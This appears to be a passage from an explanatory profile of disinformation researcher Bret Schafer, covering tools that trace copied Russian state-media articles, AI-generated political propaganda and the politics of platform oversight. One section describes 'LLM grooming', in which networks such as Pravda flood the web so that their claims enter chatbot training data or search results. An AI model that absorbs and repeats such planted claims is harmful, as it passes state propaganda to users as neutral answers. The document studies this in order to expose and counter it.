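A user enters a headline, a passage or a web address. The tool looks for similar text through Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, the news database GDELT and a plagiarism checker. It then scores each result by gestalt string matching, which finds the longest stretch of text that two documents share, then the longest shared stretches on either side of it, and so on. The standard formula is

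similarity = 2M / (A + B)

where M is the number of matching characters and A and B are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 100 per cent. But suppose a site copies a 3,000-character article word for word onto a page with another 3,000 characters of menus and sidebars. The score is then 6,000 / 9,000, or 67 per cent. This is why researchers who compare whole pages cannot insist on a near-perfect match.

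The tool's other function compares technical traces, such as the advertising and analytics codes in a site's pages. Two sites with the same code often have the same operator. Registration records can also point to a shared operator. In PolitiFact's *United Facts of America*, Peter Benzoni described an RT story that appeared almost in full on both "Little Rock AR News" and "Albuquerque Breaking News". Researchers used shared registration details to find a network of fake local news sites.

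### Copies of RT articles

Schafer was first author of the 2024 study of where RT's articles spread after the European Union banned the outlet in March 2022. The team took all 490 opinion pieces that RT published in English in 2023, because these have distinctive wording and usually an author's name. It added 497 articles with "Zelensky" in the headline and 560 with "NATO", for a total of 1,547. It ran each article through the Laundromat twice, once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium.

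The searches returned more than 60,000 pages from 3,600 domains. The team kept only domains with an average match score of at least 60 per cent. It also required more pages as evidence for weaker matches, with three for a score below 70 per cent and two for a score from 70 to just under 80. After a manual check, 386 domains remained.

The American searches found 330 of them and the Belgian searches found 321. RT's own site was missing from the Belgian results, so search engines were complying with the ban, but they still led Europeans to the same articles on other sites. The published count of links is less reliable, because the three samples add up to 4,859 but the stated total is 5,792.

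The sites had little in common. Man Stuff News covered grilling and off-road cars, and took its world news almost entirely from RT. Al Manar, the television station of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, also reprinted RT. Four abandoned domains, one of which had once sold women's formal wear, now had pages that looked just like RT's. Three days after the EU ban, RT's parent company registered a mirror site, an exact copy at another address. Reddit blocks links to RT, but its users got around this by linking to the mirror.

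The figure of 386 includes sites that are not deceptive, such as social media platforms, web archives and Ground News, which openly gathers reports from many outlets so that readers can compare them. The 42 domains that had an average score above 80 per cent and appeared at least five times give a better idea of the core. Schafer and colleagues considered it almost certain that these were not reprinting RT by accident.

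They also wrote that their methods "cannot determine intent". A site's owners may share the Kremlin's views or just want free articles to run ads beside, and RT may not know the site exists. The team probably missed many copies, since the tool checked only the first 40 results from each search engine and was poor at detecting translations.

Before the 2024 American election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy turned the method into a daily service. Hamilton 2.0 supplied new RT articles in English and Spanish, and the Laundromat searched for copies. In September and October, the Alliance found nearly 600 RT articles on the Big News Network, whose owner runs more than 500 sites that resemble local or national papers, such as the *Chicago Chronicle*. Most of the copies credited RT, so the main problem was the misleading sites they appeared on rather than a hidden source.

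Rurtnews, a mirror registered in April 2024, was more suspicious because it shared a Google Analytics code with RT's own site, which is much better evidence of a link to RT than matching articles would be. The largest audience was in Spanish. *El Universal*, a Venezuelan daily aligned with Nicolás Maduro's government, reprinted RT and had more than five million followers on X.

### A Polish law firm's blog

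Translation makes a story harder to trace. The Polish site Lega Artis, for example, appeared to be the blog of a small law firm. During the pandemic it offered legal forms for people fighting health restrictions. In February 2022 it renamed itself "an independent informational portal" and began to criticise Ukraine. By January 2024 it had published 3,066 articles, up to 24 in a day, although nobody could identify its staff. It drew nearly 10,000 page views a day.

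Researchers from the University of Amsterdam and Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń investigated it with the Alliance for Securing Democracy's tool. Schafer is not a named author, though Kamila Koronska, who worked on the Polish research, co-wrote the RT study with him. The Alliance's *From Russia With Spin* describes how they worked back from the blog to its source.

They first found that Lega Artis carried the same Google advertising code as two other news blogs, News na Dziś and Daily Blitz, so the same account was probably collecting the advertising income from all three. They then compared titles and addresses on the three sites. About 970 Lega Artis articles, nearly a third, also appeared on Daily Blitz, and 384 appeared on News na Dziś.

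To find the original source, the researchers searched for the Polish text, but they found only a partial match, on a site that quoted RIA Novosti. They then translated the article into Russian, searched again, and found it at RIA Novosti. They did the same with other Lega Artis stories about President Zelenskyy and traced every one to Russian state media.

A story could therefore start at a Russian state agency, appear in Polish on a supposed law firm's blog with a new picture and no credit, and then appear on two more sites that seemed to confirm it. A Polish reader who found it there would have had no obvious reason to suspect a Russian source. Right-wing politicians were among those who shared the blog's articles.

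The evidence that Lega Artis copied these stories is strong, but there were only a handful, and the researchers had picked articles that criticised Zelenskyy. These stories do not show how much of the site's other output came from Russia, or that any Russian agency paid for or knew about the copying. The site kept running after it was exposed, and *Lega Artis' Rise to Prominence* (Koronska, Benzoni and colleagues, 2025) found that its reach on social media was still growing, even though EU sanctions make it illegal to help such outlets spread their content.

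### Proposed remedies

Blocking a state outlet's website does not stop its articles from circulating elsewhere. In 2022, Brandt and colleagues asked search companies to label state media in their results, warn users when results on a contested term were poor, and explain how they rank state content. They also wanted reprints labeled and linked to the original, because someone who reads a *China Daily* article in the *Helsinki Times* won't see a label attached to *China Daily*. They urged news outlets to reconsider their agreements with state media.

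They also advised officials, researchers and activists competing with Beijing for attention to find out which words their audiences search for and use those words. Schafer's student paper on NATO had similarly called for more listening. He returned to the subject of government communication in September 2023 with *A Strategy for US Public Diplomacy in the Age of Disinformation*, written with Brandt and Rachael Dean Wilson.

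## What Schafer has said about AI-generated content and elections

Most of Schafer's public comments on artificial intelligence are a sentence or two long and appear in news stories. They concern how governments and politicians use text, images, audio and video produced by generative AI. The main exception to their brevity is a radio interview of about 50 minutes from November 2025, in which he explained what he thought AI had and had not changed about propaganda.

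Schafer has spoken to reporters since at least January 2018, when he talked to the Associated Press about #ReleaseTheMemo. Ivy.fm's podcast index, *Podcast appearances and mentions of bret schafer*, lists 24 episodes up to November 2025, a few of them twice. In 2021 he discussed Russian attacks on Western vaccines. In March 2023 he lectured at the Institute of World Politics in Washington on China's adoption of Russian narratives, and in September 2024 he talked to POLITICO about a Russian scheme built around conservative American influencers. He has also appeared on local television, where, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, he advised state and local election officials on preparing for AI-generated disinformation. The BBC, Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* have quoted or interviewed him about the war in Iran since he joined ISD-US.

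### Real footage with a false context

Schafer has long argued that propagandists do not need advanced technology. On an April 2021 podcast about the pandemic, he said that outright falsehoods were less common than "true bits of information where necessary context has been removed". He made a similar point in June 2024, when *The Guardian* asked him about videos that showed President Biden "looking lost". He said this "old-fashioned" manipulation had been "perfectly capable of misleading and manipulating people for quite a long time" (Alliance for Securing Democracy, *Bret Schafer quoted in The Guardian on Social Media Videos*, 2024).

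He still held this view in WXXI's 2025 radio interview, *AI, propaganda, and the future of democracy*. More often than not, he said, successful campaigns take a real picture and change its date or caption. This requires no skill and is harder for platforms to catch because the image is genuine. He gave no figures for how often successful campaigns do this, so the claim rests on his experience.

### Trump's AI videos

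In October 2025, President Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself wearing a crown and dropping what looked like excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. In *How Trump's Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook* (Schneid and Chow, 2025), Schafer called such posts a "complete shift" in political communication. He said elected leaders were now using material that once belonged on Reddit, and he did not think this was good for the country.

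Others also saw a break, though "complete shift" is a strong phrase for it. In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) described Trump's White House as the first to use AI-generated imagery in everyday communication. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended the jet video as satire and called Trump probably the most effective person ever to use social media for that purpose.

Schafer agreed that nobody would mistake the jet video for a real event, but he complained about coarseness and the incentives politicians face. He told WXXI that the politicians who get the most engagement on X tend to get the cable news appearances, even if they have little influence in Congress, so bad behavior online is rewarded.

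But he was too quick to treat the administration's AI posts as mostly harmless to the truth. Schneid and Chow noted that Trump had also shared a video promoting "medbeds", a nonexistent hospital technology. The American Prospect (2026) reported that in January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. Unlike the crown and the jet, that picture could easily be mistaken for an unaltered photograph.

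Schafer said the real test for platforms would come when a candidate attacked an opponent with AI-generated material, perhaps with a small label, and then defended it as satire or as a way of making a point. In the 2026 campaign, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading aloud his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner.

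This is close to what Schafer described, though a party committee made the video and the words were Talarico's own. A rule against false statements would therefore not cover it. But the committee invented his delivery, and tone of voice and expression can change how voters interpret a sentence.

### Cheaper propaganda and convincing audio

Schafer's main claim about AI is that it makes propaganda cheaper to produce in bulk. In 2017, employees in St Petersburg wrote the posts by hand. He told WXXI that AI is "Ford in the information age", letting operators produce far more material, faster and of better quality. The programme's host, Evan Dawson, cited a Stanford study that supports the point about quality. When people edited the prompts and chose the best results, articles by GPT-3, a 2020 model, were on average at least as persuasive as real propaganda. Later models write much better than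 GPT-3, so the finding probably understates what an operator can do now.

Commercial publishers have exploited the same savings. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) described a network of YouTube channels that used synthetic presenters and machine-written scripts about the war in Ukraine to collect nearly two billion views. So a large volume of AI-generated war content is not in itself a sign of a government campaign.

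Schafer thought deepfakes were becoming more common but remained rarer than people had feared. He said deepfake videos still had visible flaws in late 2025 but might lose them within a year or two. Fake audio worried him more because it gives listeners no visual clues. He gave the example of Slovakia, where a fake recording of an opposition leader talking about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer circulated just before an election.

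Schafer's example is weaker than he made it sound. He said the election was in early 2024 and very close, but it took place in September 2023, and Progressive Slovakia, the party of the man in the recording, lost by about five percentage points. Schafer admitted that nobody knows whether the recording changed the result. The example still shows how little time a campaign has to expose a fake released in the last days before a vote.

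### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Schafer also told WXXI that Russia was trying to influence chatbots' answers, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming" after the large language models that chatbots run on. He presented it as a continuation of what Russian outlets had done to search engines. After a missile brought down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Western media covered the case when something new happened, while Russian media covered it every day, so a student looking up the crash was likely to find the Russian version first.

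Schafer said operators try to influence chatbots by setting up websites that they do not expect people to read and repeatedly publishing the same claims there. AI developers collect huge numbers of web pages to train their models, and some pages from these sites end up in the training data. A user who asks a neutral question may then get a pro-Russian answer, though "not all the time", Schafer said.

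He did not name a network, but the best-known example is Pravda, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In April 2026 DFRLab reported on an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. The audit found content from Pravda and from Glassbridge, a set of pro-Beijing sites, and signs that models had absorbed some of it.

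This is good evidence that the material reaches a common source of training data, which is one step in Schafer's account, but it doesn't measure how often the material changes an answer. A chatbot can also pick up a Pravda page by searching the web to answer a question, even if the page wasn't in its training data. That would be closer to the problem Schafer and his colleagues studied in search engines in 2022, and easier to fix, because blocking a site from search results is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

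Both routes worry Schafer's colleagues. In February 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, hosted ISD's Joseph Bodnar at an event on the subject (FDD, 2026). FDD argued that state outlets were filling a gap left by established news organisations and positioning their articles for chatbots to cite.

The number of voters this affects is uncertain. For ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), three of Schafer's colleagues, including Peter Benzoni, tested six leading models on questions about American voting procedures. They wrote that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily but that only a small share of voters knowingly turn to them for information about politics. Others may get such information from AI unknowingly, because search engines now put AI-generated summaries above their results. Schafer said that most users read no further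 than these summaries.

He thought China had an advantage over Russia because Chinese companies build widely used models. Beijing can keep the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings out of the training data, whereas Moscow has to get its version of events into models built by others.

### AI forgeries in the Iran war

In early March 2026, soon after the Iran conflict began on 28 February, Schafer told the BBC that AI-generated war propaganda was not new but that its use by major state media outlets was "striking". ISD's *AI floods the Iran conflict narrative with misinformation and state influence* (2026) reproduces his comment that Iranian state media had used deepfakes so often that they seemed to be "a feature of their war reporting rather than a bug".

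A week later he said on Fox News that he thought the videos were meant for people abroad, especially in the Middle East, because most Iranians were cut off from the internet. He thought they exaggerated Iran's military strength to frighten those viewers. Some videos still had flaws, such as unnatural camera movements or odd-looking smoke, but people scrolling quickly could easily miss them, according to ISD's *Iran floods global social media with AI content during ongoing conflict* (2026). Four months earlier he had said that viewers should still be able to recognise an AI-generated video. That April, Bodnar called the AI tools "incredibly good and efficient" in ISD's *AI playing crucial role in Iranian propaganda war* (2026).

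Other researchers were more cautious about Iran's share of the false material. PolitiFact reported that many of the accounts spreading it had no known link to the government. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab told PolitiFact that the content Iran places covertly is biased but "rarely wholly invented". Brooking was talking about fake news sites and proxy outlets, and Schafer about state broadcasters, so both may be right. If so, Iran was, surprisingly, more willing to fabricate under its own name than in secret.

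By April, Schafer was talking less about forgeries and more about Iran's use of humor. He told the *New York Times* that Iran's diplomats had adopted the "Gen Z language of the internet" and had recast a brutal regime as "a plucky, fun underdog". In May he told the *Wall Street Journal* that engagement with the diplomats' accounts was 30 times higher than before the war, according to ISD's *Iran’s meme strategy blurs the line between entertainment and propaganda* (2026).

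That figure matches the rise in total likes that his colleagues Sikora and Bodnar found. But the accounts were also posting far more. Likes per post, which better measure each post's appeal, rose only about ninefold.

A separate count in ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) supports the first on volume. It found that 98 embassy and consulate accounts published more than 42,600 posts between 28 February and 10 May and drew nearly 600 million views, or about 14,000 per post. Neither count measures opinion, so they can't confirm the "underdog" remark.

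Schafer has said less about the opposite danger, that people will dismiss real footage as fake. The Cipher Brief reported that during the war a bogus research institute published a supposed forensic analysis of a *New York Times* photograph. The analysis used a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, which made the result meaningless, but the false conclusion still got more than 600,000 views on X. Schafer advised WXXI's listeners to be "exceptionally skeptical" of AI-generated answers but not to distrust everything, because people who trust nothing stop informing themselves.

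### Russian stories and the 2026 midterms

Schafer told the same programme that Russian operators were "vultures". He said they almost always spread arguments that Americans are already having, rather than creating them "whole cloth".

Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, is an important exception. Its operators invent a story, place it online and use influencers to spread it until ordinary users repeat it. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 of its stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases, including a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. They described their method to Jackson and Hendrix in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026).

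Warren and Linvill tracked each story by an unusual keyword. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story appeared, for example, and nobody could discuss it without the word "Cartier". They calculated what share of all X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained the keyword, before and after the story's release. In the week after release, the stories made up about 8 per cent of all posts about him on average.

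This is a large effect, and stronger evidence than a view count because it compares the story with the rest of the conversation. But the researchers chose well-documented stories, which were probably among the more successful ones, and a keyword count includes people mocking or debunking the claim. The count also measures what people talked about, which Linvill argued was the campaign's real aim, and not what they believed.

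Linvill said the campaign had released new stories as recently as the week before the interview, which appeared in December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. But the 8 per cent figure comes from stories released between 2023 and 2025, so it does not measure foreign influence on the midterms.

### Interference and ordinary politics

In September 2024, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Zelenskyy visited an arms factory in Scranton, Pennsylvania, a state that could decide the result. A Ukrainian analyst told RFE/RL that the visit was meant to show that aid to Ukraine created American jobs. Republicans saw it as a campaign event for the Democrats. Elise Stefanik, a member of the House leadership, called it an abuse of taxpayer funds in the Washington Examiner. A writer for the foreign policy site Responsible Statecraft also thought it came "awfully close" to looking like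 a campaign stop.

That October, the Alliance for Securing Democracy published *Manufacturing Controversy*, an article on the dispute. The Alliance's election page lists no author for it, so it is not evidence of Schafer's own view.

Schafer has been clearer about his general standard. He told WXXI that his team studies how foreign governments get information in front of people "so they don't know the source". He defined a troll narrowly, as someone whose job is to provoke people online, which excludes people who disagree in good faith, even rudely. By this standard, the factory visit was ordinary politics, because everyone knew who Zelenskyy was and what he wanted. The standard does not determine whether the visit was wise or fair to the Republicans.

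US agencies have treated election interference and election influence as separate activities since 2020, according to The Fulcrum. Interference is generally illegal, while the law on influence is less clear because much influence is speech.

When a listener asked whether the United States also runs such campaigns, Schafer described a Defense Department contractor that had used fake Filipino accounts to turn people in the Philippines against a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. He called the campaign "really kind of gross" and guessed that some American operations were continuing.

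### Rules for platforms

Schafer's main proposal is for independent auditors to inspect social media companies as they inspect banks, checking whether a company misuses personal data or systematically hides certain opinions. He does not want the government to decide which posts are true. He prefers audits to rules about a particular technology because the technology changes too quickly. He recalled that everyone wanted to regulate bots in 2017, but hardly anyone mentioned them three years later.

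Schafer praised the European Union for at least trying to regulate, though he disliked some of its rules. American technology companies argue that regulation would slow them down while China moves ahead. He called this "compelling" but rejected it. When Dawson brought up the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, Schafer took no position on the pause but said that regulators work slowly.

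Research by his colleagues supports the case for more disclosure. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that the major platforms had built AI into their products before the midterms but had revealed little about how they tested these features or how far AI had replaced human moderators. Vetted researchers have a legal right to platform data in the EU, but researchers in the United States depend on what companies choose to share.

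Schafer said that audits would not "get into speech", but some of his other suggestions do. He wanted platforms to stop promoting fake accounts that exist to enrage people, and he wanted search engines to rank some sources as more trustworthy than others. For example, he said a parent searching for a lice treatment should not find advice to use bleach. Nearly everyone would agree with that, but agreeing on trustworthy sources for a disputed political question is much harder, and a company or auditor would still have to choose them.

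### The closure of federal units

Conservatives object to this whole field on free speech grounds. Republicans in Congress have held hearings on what they call the "censorship industrial complex", by which they mean officials, researchers and platforms working together to suppress lawful opinions. They worry that a private request from the White House carries an implied threat, and that a claim of foreign influence can discredit Americans who simply hold unpopular views. The press's misuse of Hamilton 68 lends some support to the second concern.

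Schafer conceded to WXXI that the Biden administration's contacts with platforms during the pandemic had backfired and were to a degree "backroom deals". He said he did not understand why officials would have pushed Facebook to remove posts about a laboratory origin for COVID-19. But he rejected the claim that the administration had systematically censored conservatives. He is not a neutral judge of this because, as he acknowledged, the same critics had attacked him and his colleagues.

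In 2025 the Trump administration closed units that tracked foreign influence at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center. She called its work redundant and criticised its alleged role in the assessment of Russian interference in 2016. David Salvo, Schafer's superior, called the decision a "gift to America's adversaries", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

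Schafer's own view of the closures is less well documented. The German Marshall Fund lists a France 24 story headlined "Foreign interference: the Trump administration's unlikely gift to Russia" among his press appearances, but the headline is France 24's wording, not his.

The free speech argument is stronger against officials who press platforms to delete posts than against analysts who track foreign governments. An intelligence unit can describe a Russian campaign without asking platforms to remove posts, although a platform may act on the unit's findings.

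The closures also made it harder to know what foreign governments were doing. CNN reported that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026 left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time since Russia's operation in 2016. In the previous year's assessment, the agencies had warned that foreign powers would use AI to target voters. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argued that the government was underprepared for the midterms. Gabbard's office disagreed, telling The Record that it had "an expansive team of professionals" working on election security and was briefing officials as fully as in earlier election years.
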